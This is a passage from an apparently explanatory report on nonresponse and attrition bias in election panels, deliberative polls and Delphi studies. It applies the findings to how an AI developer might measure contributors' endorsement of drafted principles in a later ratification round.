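The effect of interest has also weakened since 1980. Thornton and Dejesus Lina modeled it as changing steadily over time, and their estimates implied that by 2016 it had shrunk to a small fraction of its original size. They suggest this may be because political engagement now has more influence on who agrees to the first interview. If uninterested people increasingly refuse at the start, fewer of them are left to drop out later. The same could happen in an AI project, so a high and even return rate would not rule out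 that the contributors were unusually interested from the beginning.

Longer gaps between interviews give people more opportunity to drop out, so Thornton and Dejesus Lina also examined two four-year panels, one from 2000 to 2004 with 1,460 people and one from 2016 to 2020 with 3,911. In both, the most interested people had odds of returning 50% to 60% higher than the least interested.

In some household panels, political interest is less closely related to who stays. In an appendix to *You Either Got It or You Don't?*, a study of how stable political interest is over people's lives, Prior compared people who stayed in such panels for many years with the full first-wave samples. In the British Household Panel Survey, the 9,893 people asked in 1991 averaged 48.1 on a 0–100 scale of political interest. The 4,275 who answered the question in all 11 waves that included it, over 14 years, had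 averaged 48.2 in 1991. In Switzerland, people who completed every wave had been 3.7 points more interested than average at the start. In the longest-running German sample, the largest gap in any year was just under four points.

The difference between election and household panels may come from their subject matter. *Looking Beyond Demographics* (Frankel and Hillygus, 2013) reports earlier research finding that political interest can predict dropout from surveys on any topic, but especially from surveys about politics. Household panels ask mostly about work, income and family. By this reasoning, a company asking people to return to a document about AI should worry more about their interest in AI than in politics, and would need to measure interest in AI in the first round.

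### Strength and direction of opinion

People with strong opinions might be more willing to give them a second time. Thornton and Dejesus Lina describe work by Amnon Cavari and Guy Freedman suggesting that surveys overstate polarisation because committed partisans are more willing to take part. Jonathan Mellon and Christopher Prosser replied that polarisation and response rates have both changed over time, so a correlation between them does not show that one affects the other.

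Thornton and Dejesus Lina found no sign that more polarised people were more likely to give another interview after their first. They measured polarisation in three ways. Partisan strength is how firmly a person identifies with a party. Affective polarisation is the difference between a person's ratings of the two main parties. Issue extremity is how far a person's answers lie from the midpoint on five policy questions, such as defence spending and health insurance.

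With other characteristics held constant, neither partisan strength nor affective polarization predicted who completed the post-election interview. People with more extreme issue positions were slightly less likely to complete it, with odds about 10% lower for each point on the scale from zero to three. In the two four-year panels, none of the three measures had a statistically significant effect. Strong partisans completed the second interview more often in the early 1980s, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the series.

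This is mildly reassuring for a ratification round. If people with strong views on both sides returned more readily, the company would hear too little from people with no firm view, and its endorsement share could be too high or too low. But the five policy questions concern government spending and services. Someone near the middle on all five could still feel strongly about whether a chatbot should discuss suicide, and that opinion might well affect whether they reply.

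An endorsement figure depends more directly on which side people take. Thornton and Dejesus Lina expected supporters of the winning candidate to return more often because they tend to be happier after an election. In the main analysis, supporters of the losing candidate were about as likely to complete the second interview as similar supporters of the winner, and intended abstainers were less likely. From 2016 to 2020, however, the odds of returning were about 50% higher for intended abstainers and about 60% higher for supporters of the losing candidate than for similar people who had intended to vote for the winner, Donald Trump. The 2000–2004 estimates were in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

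So the side people took was sometimes related to whether they came back, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. A company that assumes satisfied contributors are more likely to reply could adjust its figure in the wrong direction.

### Age, education and race

Frankel and Hillygus studied two panels with data on a wide range of personal characteristics. The American National Election Studies ran the first online in 2008 and 2009. Of the 1,623 people who completed its first wave, 32% did not complete the fifth, about four months later. The General Social Survey ran the second, interviewing people mainly face to face in 2006, 2008 and 2010, and lost 33% of eligible first-wave respondents by the third interview.

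In both, the people who dropped out were younger on average, by five years online and four years in the General Social Survey. They were also less educated and less likely to be white. Frankel and Hillygus report the make-up of the two groups, which can be converted into approximate return rates:

| Panel | Group | Return rate | Return rate of everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online election panel | Non-white | 57% | 70% |
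| Online election panel | Preferred a language other than English | 47% | 70% |
| General Social Survey | Born outside the United States | 50% | 70% |
| General Social Survey | Did not vote in 2004 | 60% | 71% |

These rates suggest what return ratios are realistic. The largest ratio in the table is about 1.5, for language, and the ratio for voters and non-voters is about 1.2. Both are far below the ratio of four that would eliminate the invented company's majority. However, these ratios compare people by background, and a contributor's opinion of the draft could be more closely related than background to whether they answer questions about it.

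With other characteristics held constant, the predicted dropout rate for highly educated people was lower than for the least educated, by nine points in the online panel and 20 points in the General Social Survey. Thornton and Dejesus Lina leave education out of their models, so some of the effect they attribute to political interest may be due to education. Education probably does not explain the whole effect, because interest still made a difference of 12 points in the online panel when Frankel and Hillygus controlled for education.

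Differences in who stays in a panel can also grow over time while overall attrition remains stable. In a paper summarised by Thornton and Dejesus Lina, Kristen Olson and Lindsey Witt found this pattern in the American National Election Studies from 1964 to 2004. Retention fell among younger, female, less educated and non-white respondents compared with older, male, more educated and white ones, and it rose among Republicans. Non-voters had higher attrition throughout.

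Age predicts who returns even less reliably. In the 2000–2004 panel, a 60-year-old's odds of returning were about 80% higher than those of an otherwise similar 30-year-old. In the 2016–2020 panel, they were about 20% lower. One possible reason is that the 2004 interviews were all by phone and the 2020 ones were all online, but Thornton and Dejesus Lina did not test this. In the pre- and post-election interviews, age made no difference.

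Black and Hispanic respondents were less likely to return in both four-year panels, even with political interest held constant. Combining all minorities into one group can hide differences between them, as a New Zealand study shows. *Demographic and Psychological Predictors of Panel Attrition* (Satherley, Milojev and colleagues, 2015) followed 6,518 people who had answered a postal questionnaire in 2009. Māori respondents were more likely than New Zealanders of European descent to stop replying, but no more likely to withdraw explicitly. Asian respondents were more likely both to stop replying and to withdraw explicitly. For Pacific respondents, the study found no clear difference in either outcome after controlling for age, education and other characteristics.

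### Experience of the first round

A company has little control over these background characteristics, but it can control the first round. Frankel and Hillygus argue that people decide whether to continue based partly on how the first interview went. In the General Social Survey, they predict that people whose first interviewer had nearly 12 years of experience would be ten percentage points less likely to drop out than people whose interviewer had three months. People whom the interviewer rated as friendly or cooperative were 31 percentage points less likely to drop out than those rated as restless, impatient or hostile.

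The online panel had no interviewers, but its first questionnaire ended with a box for comments. The model predicts that people who wrote something negative were 14 points more likely to drop out than those who wrote something positive or neutral. This result depends on the statistical controls, since before adjustment about 7% of both those who stayed and those who left had written negative comments.

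The organisers lent people without internet access at home a device that connected to their television. These people were 16 percentage points more likely to drop out than similar people who did not need the device. A company that recruits people unfamiliar with chatbots and lends them equipment or gives them instructions could also lose many of them in the second round.

Respondents who gave money as their only reason for joining were 14 points more likely to drop out than similar people who gave other reasons, such as wanting a say in how decisions were made. They made up about 3% of those who stayed and 5% of those who left. People who refused to answer a question in the first wave were also 14 points more likely to leave.

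People who took three weeks to complete the first wave were also 27 percentage points more likely to drop out than people who completed it on the first day. Some of this gap may reflect how the study was run. The organisers gave people who were slow to finish the fourth wave more time and then did not invite them to the fifth, so Frankel and Hillygus counted some people as dropouts who never had a chance to answer. But they got nearly identical results when they counted only people who had missed both waves as dropouts.

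A company could easily record most of this, including how long each contributor took to respond, which questions they skipped and what they wrote in a comment box. Frankel and Hillygus found that adding such information hardly changed the effects of age, race and education, so weighting on those characteristics would miss some of what it captures.

### Leaving, lapsing and coming back

A single follow-up divides people into those who return and those who don't, but longer panels show that many people miss some waves and answer later ones. In the online election panel, 48% of the people who completed the final wave had missed at least one earlier wave. The share of original respondents who were missing fell from 32% at the fifth wave to 30% at the twenty-first, because some came back after the organisers raised the payments.

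The New Zealand study had a similar mix. It retained 68% of its original respondents in the second year, 60% in the third and 62% in the fourth. Leaving out people who had died, Satherley and colleagues sorted respondents into four groups:

| Group | People | Share | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered all four waves | 3,088 | 48% | 51 |
| Missed some waves | 1,733 | 27% | 44 |
| Never answered again but did not withdraw | 1,065 | 17% | 40 |
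| Told the researchers they were withdrawing | 499 | 8% | 53 |

Twice as many people stopped responding without explanation as withdrew openly, and the silent group was 13 years younger on average. A company that studied only the contributors who wrote back to refuse would therefore be misled about its non-returners.

Compared with similar people who gave no landline number in the first wave, those who gave one had about half the odds of dropping out rather than answering every wave. Part of the difference could be that researchers had another way to reach them. People who intend to continue may also be more willing to share their number.

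Personality had a modest effect. Conscientious people, who tend to be orderly and finish what they start, were more likely to answer every wave. According to Satherley and colleagues, Peter Lugtig found something similar in a Dutch internet panel. Lugtig used a statistical method to sort people into nine groups by their pattern of responses. The "loyal stayers", who were most likely to respond, were more conscientious than the "lurkers", who responded less often, and the "fast attriters", who soon stopped. The lurkers were more extraverted, and the fast attriters were more agreeable. This evidence is weak because another study of the same panel found no link between conscientiousness and how long people stayed.

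If agreeable people are also more inclined to approve whatever text they receive, losing them early would lower the endorsement figure in a ratification study, whereas most discussions of attrition focus on figures that are too high. But Satherley and colleagues found no clear effect of agreeableness in New Zealand, and neither panel asked people to approve anything.

Life changes can also lead people to leave. In *Attrition in the Swiss Household Panel*, Voorpostel and Lipps (2011) used yearly telephone interviews from 1999 to 2009 to check whether people who reported a change between two waves were more likely to stop cooperating afterwards. Of 9,712 people, 77% cooperated every time the researchers reached their household, 15% missed some waves and came back, and 8% dropped out permanently. Gaining or losing a partner roughly doubled the odds of dropping out permanently, and starting or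 leaving a job raised them by about three quarters. Most of the other effects were weak.

In the Swiss panel, people with more political interest were less likely to drop out, but people whose interest had recently risen were more likely to. Similarly, club members tended to stay, but people who had just joined a club tended to leave. Voorpostel and Lipps suggest that people who take on new commitments have less time, and that the survey is the first thing they give up. Their analysis needed two completed waves to measure a change, so it excludes everyone who left right after the first. In a ratification round with only one follow-up, all the dropouts would be people who left at that point.

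### Effects on averages and on other conclusions

Even when dropouts differ from stayers, the results may hardly change. Frankel and Hillygus tested this by predicting how dropouts would have answered the fifth wave, based on what they knew about them. Among people who completed the wave, 48% were very interested in the primary elections. Adding the dropouts' predicted answers lowered this to 46%. The share who read the news daily fell from 37% to 35%, and the share who were very concerned about global warming stayed at 20%.

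The same correction had a larger effect on a comparison between men and women. Among people who stayed, women were more likely than men to say they were very interested in the campaign, and the difference was statistically significant until the correction was applied. The two sets of estimates overlapped, so this does not show that attrition created the difference. Still, a researcher who ignored the dropouts would have reported a finding that the corrected data do not support.

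A company could make the same mistake with its endorsement figures. If it reported that women supported the draft more than men did, or that support was equally strong in every age group, the claim would depend on who was missing from each group. These comparisons could be wrong even if the overall figure were nearly right.

The corrections could also be too small. Frankel and Hillygus based their predictions on a limited set of variables and warn that this may have understated how much dropouts differed from stayers. The method assumes that answers are missing at random given those variables.

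In *You Either Got It or You Don't?*, Prior examined whether attrition affects estimates of how stable people's interest in politics is over time. He compared how strongly interest in one wave correlated with interest in another among people who completed every wave and among people who missed some. The average difference ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 across ten samples, and Prior concludes that attrition is not a serious problem for most of the samples. But in the British household panel, the correlations were consistently a little higher among people who never missed a wave, so their interest was slightly more stable.

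This is consistent with the Swiss finding that people going through changes are more likely to leave. Voorpostel and Lipps conclude that panels capture some kinds of change less well than others because the most loyal respondents tend to change less. The contributors who return for a ratification round could likewise be those whose views have changed least. The company might then conclude that contributors' opinions had stayed the same between the first round and the draft, when the people whose opinions had changed were missing from the second round.

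Older tests for attrition bias were mostly reassuring. Frankel and Hillygus cite Larry Bartels, who found "rather little evidence" of significant bias in the 1992–1996 election panel, although the people who remained were more interested in politics and more likely to vote. They also note that response rates were higher when those older tests were done. In *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*, Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2023) report that most political scientists who run experiments "all but ignore" attrition.

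### Answering another survey and approving a draft

Researchers asked members of these panels for their opinions in each wave, but nobody asked them to approve a document based on their earlier answers. Drafters of a specification do ask this of contributors, who therefore have reasons to return or drop out that panel members don't have. A contributor who finds her own suggestion in the draft may be pleased and endorse all of it, while one who argued at length for a rule that the drafters left out may decide that taking part was pointless.

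The closest evidence in the panels is the finding about people who disliked the first interview, but they were reacting to a questionnaire rather than to a draft based on their answers. Panel researchers can compare people who stayed with people who left only on what they measured before people left, and they cannot measure opinions of a draft in the first round, before it has been written.

Universities and research institutes ran most of these panels, and their respondents had little reason to think that answering would help or harm the organiser. A company that asks contributors to endorse its drafted principles, by contrast, has an obvious interest in the result. Contributors who distrust the company may not reply because they suspect it will use any answer for publicity.

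The panels can still help a company decide what to record in the first round and which groups to watch for in the second. They also suggest that return rates usually differ only moderately between broad social groups. But they can't be used to estimate how much more likely people are to return when they like a draft than when they dislike it. That would require a study that follows people after they have seen what happened to their contributions.

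## Deliberative polls: who comes back, and with what opinion

A deliberative poll measures what members of the public think about an issue before and after they learn about it and discuss it. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, is one of the method's main developers, and Meta's Community Forum on generative AI used a version of it. These polls resemble a ratification round somewhat more than ordinary panels do, because participants work through a set of proposals in detail and some organisers contact them again months later.

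### How a deliberative poll works

Organisers draw a random sample of the public and ask them for their opinions on a list of policy proposals. They invite respondents to an event and give those who accept a briefing document with arguments for and against each proposal. At the event, participants discuss the proposals in small moderated groups and put questions to experts who disagree with one another. Participants answer the original questions again before going home. Some organisers also survey a control group that does not attend, and a few survey both groups again months later.

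America in One Room was a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that 523 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing 47 proposals about immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They stayed in the same groups of about 13 throughout and rated each proposal from 0 to 10.

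People sampled for a deliberative poll may ignore the first survey, decline the invitation, accept it but not turn up, leave before the last questionnaire, or fail to answer the follow-up. *Nonparticipation in Democratic Assemblies* reports that usually well under 10% of people respond to a first invitation to events of this kind. Better-educated and politically active people usually remain overrepresented even when organisers try to correct for it.

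Two papers on three smaller events describe the early losses in more detail. *Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll* (Hall, Wilson and Newman, 2011) covers a one-day event on energy policy in Idaho. *Understanding Participant Representativeness in Deliberative Events* (Griffin, Abdel-Monem and colleagues, 2015) compares two one-day events on the city budget in Lincoln, Nebraska.

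| | Idaho, 2009 | Lincoln, 2008 | Lincoln, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of recruitment | Letters to a random sample | Calls, mostly to random numbers | Web survey open to all residents |
| People or households asked | 2,000 | 1,586 | Unknown |
| Completed the first survey | 504 | 605 | 1,839 |
| Agreed to attend | 95 | 102 | 379 |
| Attended | 61 | 51 | 93 |

Some of these people had no chance to attend. The Idaho researchers assigned some of their 95 volunteers to control groups. In Lincoln in 2008, interviewers invited only 286 of the 605 respondents, because they stopped inviting most people once about 100 had accepted. Of the 379 volunteers in 2009, 221 said only that they might come.

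### People who accept and do not come

In Lincoln in 2008, Griffin and colleagues found no significant difference in age, sex, race or education between people who accepted the invitation and people who declined it. Among those who accepted, however, the people who came were older than the people who stayed away. In 2008, 65% of those who came were 55 or older, compared with 31% of those who stayed away. In 2009, the figures were 58% and 35%. About 26% of the city's adults were that old. The people who came in 2008 were also better educated and more often men.

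A company might end its first round by asking contributors whether they are willing to look at a draft later. The Lincoln figures suggest that their answers would poorly predict who does.

The 2008 attendees were also less convinced than the absentees that city officials have residents' best interests in mind, scoring 2.8 against 3.3 on a five-point scale. Griffin and colleagues suggest that some may have come to tell officials what those interests were. If so, distrust can motivate people to attend as well as deter them, and a company could hear more from contributors who distrust it. But only 60 people answered this question, and the other five comparisons of trust showed no clear difference between the two groups, so the result may be due to chance.

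A Finnish experiment in 2012 found that people's opinions on a subject can affect whether they take part in discussing it. The researchers began with 12,000 people and ended with 207 at a weekend discussion of immigration. Age and life situation were the best predictors of who dropped out, with people in early middle age the most likely to do so. But people with negative views of immigration were also more likely to drop out, as were people who avoid the company of those who disagree with them. A company that invites the public to discuss rules for AI could lose people who dislike AI in the same way, before anyone contributes.

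A less demanding event attracts more volunteers. Esterling, Neblo and Lazer, in *Appendix for Means, Motive, & Opportunity in Becoming Informed About Politics*, describe a US experiment that offered people an hour-long online session with their member of Congress. About 11% of those surveyed refused to take any further part, and 73% of the rest, or 65% of everyone surveyed, said they were able and willing to attend. By comparison, 36% accepted an invitation to spend a Saturday on Lincoln's budget in 2008. The subjects came from survey companies' panels and were used to such requests, so the shorter session explains only part of the difference.

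The survey company in this experiment also knew who had often ignored earlier surveys. Of 349 people with the worst records who received the follow-up questionnaire, 26% answered it. About halfway through the study, the researchers stopped sending the questionnaire to such people to save money, which excluded 269 of the 2,222 subjects. They found that their conclusions would have been the same even if all 269 had answered and shown unusually large gains in knowledge.

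A company that recruits through a commercial panel could ask for the same kind of record and use it to predict who will return. If it left poor responders off its mailing list, they would still count as non-returners.

### Return rates after the event

At America in One Room, 522 of the 523 participants completed the final questionnaire before leaving. The researchers then surveyed both groups three more times. The first two of these follow-ups had the following return rates:

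| | Deliberators | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019, before the event | 523 | 844 |
| July 2020 | 491 (94%) | 776 (92%) |
| October 2020 | 463 (89%) | 710 (84%) |

After the presidential election in November, 1,150 people from the two groups together answered, or 84% of the original 1,367.

Return rates this high can support some claims about the whole group without assumptions about the missing people. In October, 275 of the 463 deliberators who answered intended to vote for Joe Biden. Even if none of the 60 missing deliberators had intended to, Biden would still have had the support of 53% of the original 523. The invented company's return rate of 40% is too low for such a claim.

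Fishkin and colleagues also checked whether the two groups had lost different kinds of people. The share with no education beyond high school was originally 11 percentage points higher in the control group, and it was 12 points higher in October 2020. Differences in age, party and most other characteristics were similarly stable. This is good evidence that attrition did not create the differences in voting between the groups. The returners may still have differed from everyone who had taken part, because the gaps would also have stayed the same if both groups had lost, say, their least educated members at the same rate. To check for this, a company would need to compare its returners with all its contributors.

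Hall and colleagues reached fewer of their participants, interviewing 44 of the 61 attendees (72%) eight to ten months after the Idaho event.

### Why so many people come back

The event itself may explain the high return rate in America in One Room. Participants travelled to Dallas, spent days with the same dozen people and, according to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*, talked directly with presidential candidates. Someone who spends ten minutes typing suggestions for a chatbot's rules has much less to remember.

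But the control group did none of these things, and 92% of its members answered in July. The two-percentage-point gap between the groups is small enough to be chance. The four-point gap in October probably is not, but the weekend may not have caused it. The groups differed from the start, and every deliberator had been willing to give up several days to attend.

Both groups came from AmeriSpeak, a standing panel whose members have agreed to answer surveys regularly. This probably explains most of the high return rate, since many people who dislike surveys never join such a panel. NORC's *AmeriSpeak Technical Overview* reports that about 7,000 households joined in 2015, out of a sample of around 60,000 addresses. Others join and later leave. Of more than 85,000 people recruited over the years, a little over 70,000 are still available for surveys.

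The Idaho study is a better test of the effect of the event itself, because Hall and colleagues randomly assigned people to four versions of it. Everyone heard a presentation and a panel of experts. Some also received a 35-page briefing document beforehand, some joined small-group discussions, and some had both.

| Version of the event | Attended | Interviewed 8–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation and experts only | 15 | 8 (53%) |
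| With discussion | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| With briefing document | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| With both | 17 | 13 (76%) |

People who did more were more likely to be interviewed again, which would fit the idea that involvement creates attachment. But those who read a document at home returned at as high a rate as those who discussed energy with other people, and doing both did not raise the rate further. With about 15 people in each group, the first version's low rate could be due to chance. The researchers also assigned people to versions before the event, so those who turned up for each version may have differed.

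These studies can't isolate the effect of payment. The Idaho organisers paid every participant $75. In Lincoln, half of the people who had accepted came in 2008, when the organisers paid $75, and a quarter came in 2009, when they paid $35. But in 2009 the organisers also recruited people differently and included those who had said "maybe" in the count.

An online poll about climate policy gives some idea of how many people answer a later survey when there is no travel or meeting in person. In 2021, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues had 962 members of a standing panel discuss proposals in video groups with an automated moderator, and surveyed 661 others as a control group (*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*). Their analyses of a survey a year later include up to 1,215 of these 1,623 people, or 75%. The actual response rate may be higher, because the analyses leave out people who skipped certain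 questions. In America in One Room, 86% of the two groups combined answered after a year.

A company that recruits contributors from a well-run panel might therefore get most of them back even after a short questionnaire. On this evidence, a company that recruits through its own website has much less reason to expect that a memorable event would bring most of its contributors back. In both cases, the return rate doesn't count people lost at earlier stages. The 44 people interviewed in Idaho were 2% of those who received the first letter. About a third of the 61 who attended had worked or studied in energy or a related field.

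### Opinions ten months later

Even if every contributor returned for a late ratification round, their views may have changed since the principles were drafted. America in One Room shows how large such changes can be. The researchers scored each person from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) by averaging their answers on the 26 proposals that most sharply divided Republicans and Democrats.

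| Average score | Before the event | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The overall score moved 0.27 points in the liberal direction over the weekend, but two thirds of that change had disappeared by July. After Fishkin and colleagues accounted for changes in the control group's views over the same period, the weekend seemed to have had no lasting effect on the overall score.

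The overall figure hides differences between topics. Views on immigration moved by more than a point, then most of the way back. Views on the economy shifted in a conservative direction and also largely reverted. On health care, the change was small but almost all of it lasted. Support for the clauses of a specification could vary in the same way, so endorsement of the whole document could stay steady while support for one clause fell sharply.

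Suppose a company drafted its principles from answers given at the end of such a weekend and asked the participants to ratify them the following July. Endorsement could be lower than expected because participants had drifted back toward their old opinions. The company might wrongly conclude that the principles were badly drafted or that its supporters had not returned.

Opinions do not always revert. In Idaho, average support for nuclear power fell from 1.8 to 1.1 during the event, on a scale from −5 to +5. The 40 people who rated it again months later averaged 1.2 both then and at the end of the event.

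### Separating changes of mind from changes in who answers

When an average differs between two rounds, the people who answered both times may have changed their minds, or the second round may have reached a different mix of people. A researcher can separate the two by looking up the earlier answers of the people who returned:

total change = (returners' later average − returners' earlier average) + (returners' earlier average − everyone's earlier average)

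The first bracket is the change of mind among returners. The second is the change in who answers. The same formula works for percentages.

Hall and colleagues report their results in enough detail to do this for each energy option in the Idaho study. "Returners" here are the people who gave a rating in the later interview.

| | Everyone, after the event | Returners, after the event | Returners, months later | Change in who answers | Change of mind |
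|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Conservation | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Fossil fuels | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Hydropower | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Nuclear power | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

Support for fossil fuels fell by half a point among the people who rated them again. These people had been more favourable than the full group after the event, so the average barely changed, from 0.1 to 0.0. Only 28 of the 61 participants are in this comparison, partly because many of those interviewed insisted on rating coal, oil and gas separately. Of the changes of mind in the table, only the one about renewables was statistically significant.

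In America in One Room, the change in who answered made almost no difference. From September 2019 to July 2020, the average for all respondents fell 0.09 points, from 4.14 to 4.05, and the average for people who answered both times fell by the same amount. The 32 missing deliberators could not plausibly account for the reversion either. For the average of all 523 to have stayed at 3.87, those 32 would have needed to average about 1, close to the most liberal score possible.

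The change in who answers would matter much more in the invented company's ratification round. In the first round, 44% of all contributors agreed with the statement that became the draft's central principle, but 70% of those who later returned did. Suppose the company repeats the question and 60% of returners agree. Support among returners has then fallen by 10 points. If the company compares 60% with 44%, however, it will report a 16-point rise, because returners' first-round agreement was already 26 points higher than that of all contributors.

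The company can do this calculation only if it repeats some first-round questions word for word. The calculation also doesn't show whether the 600 non-returners have changed their minds.

A stable average can also hide many individual changes of opinion. In Idaho, average support for nuclear power among the 40 people who rated it again was 1.2 both times, but 60% of them gave a different rating the second time and three switched sides. Some of this is noise, because people do not use an 11-point scale the same way twice. For renewables, 68% of people gave the same rating in the later interview as they had before the event, while only 50% repeated the rating they had given at the end of it. One would expect this if many of them had gone back to their original view.

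### Which opinion should count

Fishkin and colleagues argue that when a deliberative poll is used to consult the public, participants' later return to their old opinions "does not undermine the core purpose" of the event. That purpose is to learn what people think when the issues are fresh in their minds and they have engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards, memories fade and participants go back to their usual company and news sources. On their view, policymakers can take the judgment at the end of the event as the public's recommendation.

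A developer could use the same argument to discount a disappointing ratification round. The argument has some merit, because a contributor who opens an email ten months later may have forgotten why a principle once seemed sensible, and may spend two minutes on a question that took an afternoon to discuss. If support falls for that reason, the later figure partly measures how much contributors remember of the discussion.

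However, the argument depends on participants having already judged what is being decided, as in Dallas, where they rated the actual proposals. Contributors to a specification usually haven't seen its clauses before being asked to ratify them, so rejecting a clause doesn't reverse a considered judgment of it. Contributors who only completed a short online task, without briefing or discussion, may not have formed a considered judgment of the underlying issue either.

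Later opinions are not always less informed. In the Idaho interviews, one person had made home improvements that halved his energy costs and had concluded that conservation "doesn't pay", regardless of what the event had suggested. Another had seen solar panels all over Germany and was convinced they worked. Contributors to a specification may similarly have used AI systems for months by the time they see the draft. In America in One Room, deliberators' policy scores from July 2020 matched their eventual votes at least as well as their scores from the end of the weekend did. This is unsurprising because July was closer to the election, but it suggests people meant what they said in the later survey.

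Whether later changes of opinion matter also depends on what the developer wants to claim. "After a weekend of discussion in September, 70% of participants supported this principle" remains true even if those people later change their minds. "Our contributors endorse this document" is a claim about the present, so it is false if most of them no longer support the document, however carefully they thought about the issue in September. Fishkin and colleagues defend the use of a deliberative poll as a recommendation made at a particular time, which supports only the first kind of claim.

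A developer that wants a considered judgment of the text itself could hold another discussion before asking contributors to endorse it. Judging by the Lincoln events, many contributors would probably skip a full-day discussion, and those who came might be considerably older than those who stayed away. A one-hour online session would be easier to attend but leave less time for the arguments.

A cheaper option is to send every contributor the draft and a randomly chosen half of them the main arguments for and against each clause as well. If the two halves return at similar rates and the half given the arguments endorses the draft more often, forgetting may explain part of any fall in support. The arguments might also have persuaded people who had never agreed, but the developer could check by comparing contributors who supported the underlying idea in the first round with those who did not.

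## Delphi studies and member checking: when contributors are sent a draft

In a ratification round, contributors judge a text built from their own earlier answers. Delphi studies and member checking come closer to this than election panels and deliberative polls, where people answer questions that somebody else has written. In a Delphi study, a panel rates a list of statements, sees how the whole group rated them, and rates them again. In member checking, researchers send interviewees a summary of the findings and ask whether it is right. In both, some people drop out between the first contact and the second.

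### How a Delphi study works

Early users of the Delphi method applied it to planning and technological forecasting. Medical researchers now use it to agree on core outcome sets. A core outcome set is a minimum list of results, such as survival or pain, that every trial of treatments for a condition should measure. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing these sets, describes a procedure that usually runs as follows:

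1. Researchers list candidate outcomes, taken from published trials, interviews or an open first round in which panellists suggest their own.
2. Panellists rate the importance of each outcome, often from 1 to 9, where 7 to 9 means critical and 1 to 3 means of limited importance.
3. The researchers send the list back with the group's ratings and a reminder of the panellist's own.
4. Panellists rate the outcomes again and may keep or change their ratings.
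5. After two or three rounds, the researchers declare consensus on every outcome that passes a threshold they fixed in advance. One common rule requires at least 70% of ratings to be 7 to 9 and no more than 15% to be 1 to 3.

Panellists answer separately and anonymously, so a senior or talkative member cannot dominate. Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011), in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, consider this an advantage over round-table discussion. A round typically stays open for two or three weeks, and researchers need about the same amount of time to prepare the next one.

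### How dropout can produce consensus

Suppose 100 panellists rate a statement and 65 agree with it. In the second round, 60 of those 65 return but only 20 of the other 35 do, and nobody changes their mind.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 65 | 60 |
| Do not agree | 35 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |
| Agreement | 65% | 75% |

The statement misses a 70% threshold in the first round and passes it in the second. The limit on low ratings gives only partial protection. If 16 of the 35 had rated the statement 1 to 3, low ratings would have exceeded the 15% limit in the first round. But if only eight of those 16 returned, they would make up 10% of the second round, and the researchers would declare consensus.

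The 80% return rate would not look suspicious either, because *The COMET Handbook* describes about 80% in each group of panellists as satisfactory in most situations. This is the same nonresponse bias as in the invented company's survey, but it is easier to miss here because a Delphi study is supposed to bring people closer to agreement, so a rise from 65% to 75% looks like persuasion.

Agreement in a Delphi panel sometimes rises because panellists are persuaded. Khodyakov and Chen, in *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels*, examined 1,846 responses and found that panellists moved 28% of them toward the consensus and 19% away from it. But *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* (2016) describes an experiment in which agreement fell among experts who received other panellists' reasons.

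As with the deliberative polls, we can tell the two explanations apart by following only the people who answered both rounds. In the example, their agreement is 75% in both rounds.

### Whether dissenters leave first

Sinha and colleagues warn that people with minority opinions may be more likely to drop out, because the feedback shows them that they are outnumbered and they may see no point in continuing. The paper offers a notice for panellists explaining that the results will overstate agreement if people leave for this reason. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* adds that people who withdraw may instead be short of time or less invested in the topic.

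Every panellist rated the statements in the first round, so researchers can check whether the people who left had different views. In the example, five of the 20 leavers had agreed with the statement (25%), compared with 60 of the 80 stayers (75%). *The COMET Handbook* describes a simple version of this check. Researchers average each panellist's first-round ratings across all the statements, then compare the averages of leavers and stayers within each group, such as patients or surgeons.

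An overall average can hide differences that cancel out. If leavers rate privacy 8 and politeness 4, and stayers do the reverse, both average 6. Comparing the ratings statement by statement avoids this, but with 100 statements and the usual 5% significance level, about five will show a difference by chance alone. The handbook also advises repeating the comparison after each round.

In *The Importance of Integration of Stakeholder Views in Core Outcome Set Development*, Harman, Bruce and colleagues (2015) used average ratings to check for attrition bias. Their panel of British health professionals rated outcomes for an ear condition common in children with cleft palate. In the second round, 85 of the 99 eligible people answered (86%), and in the third, 73 of 81 did (90%). The 14 people who left after the first round and the eight who left after the second did not hold extreme views, and Harman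 and colleagues conclude that attrition introduced no bias. The high return rates support that conclusion, but averages from so few leavers could not rule out differences on particular outcomes.

Another study with no detectable difference lost far more people. In *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs*, 74 people commented on draft standards for treating young people with serious emotional disorders. The researchers revised the standards and sent them back to all 74, which is close to what a ratification round would do. Only 38 (51%) returned complete answers. Their first-round ratings did not differ significantly from those of the others. However, the researchers used a strict test because they were making many comparisons. By a rough calculation, the test had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about one standard deviation or larger.

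Webbe, Duffy and colleagues (2019), in *Core outcomes in neonatology*, did find differences. They asked parents, former patients and professionals which outcomes matter most in research on newborn babies in hospital.

| Group | Started round 1 | Completed round 1 | Completed all three rounds | Share of round 1 completers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
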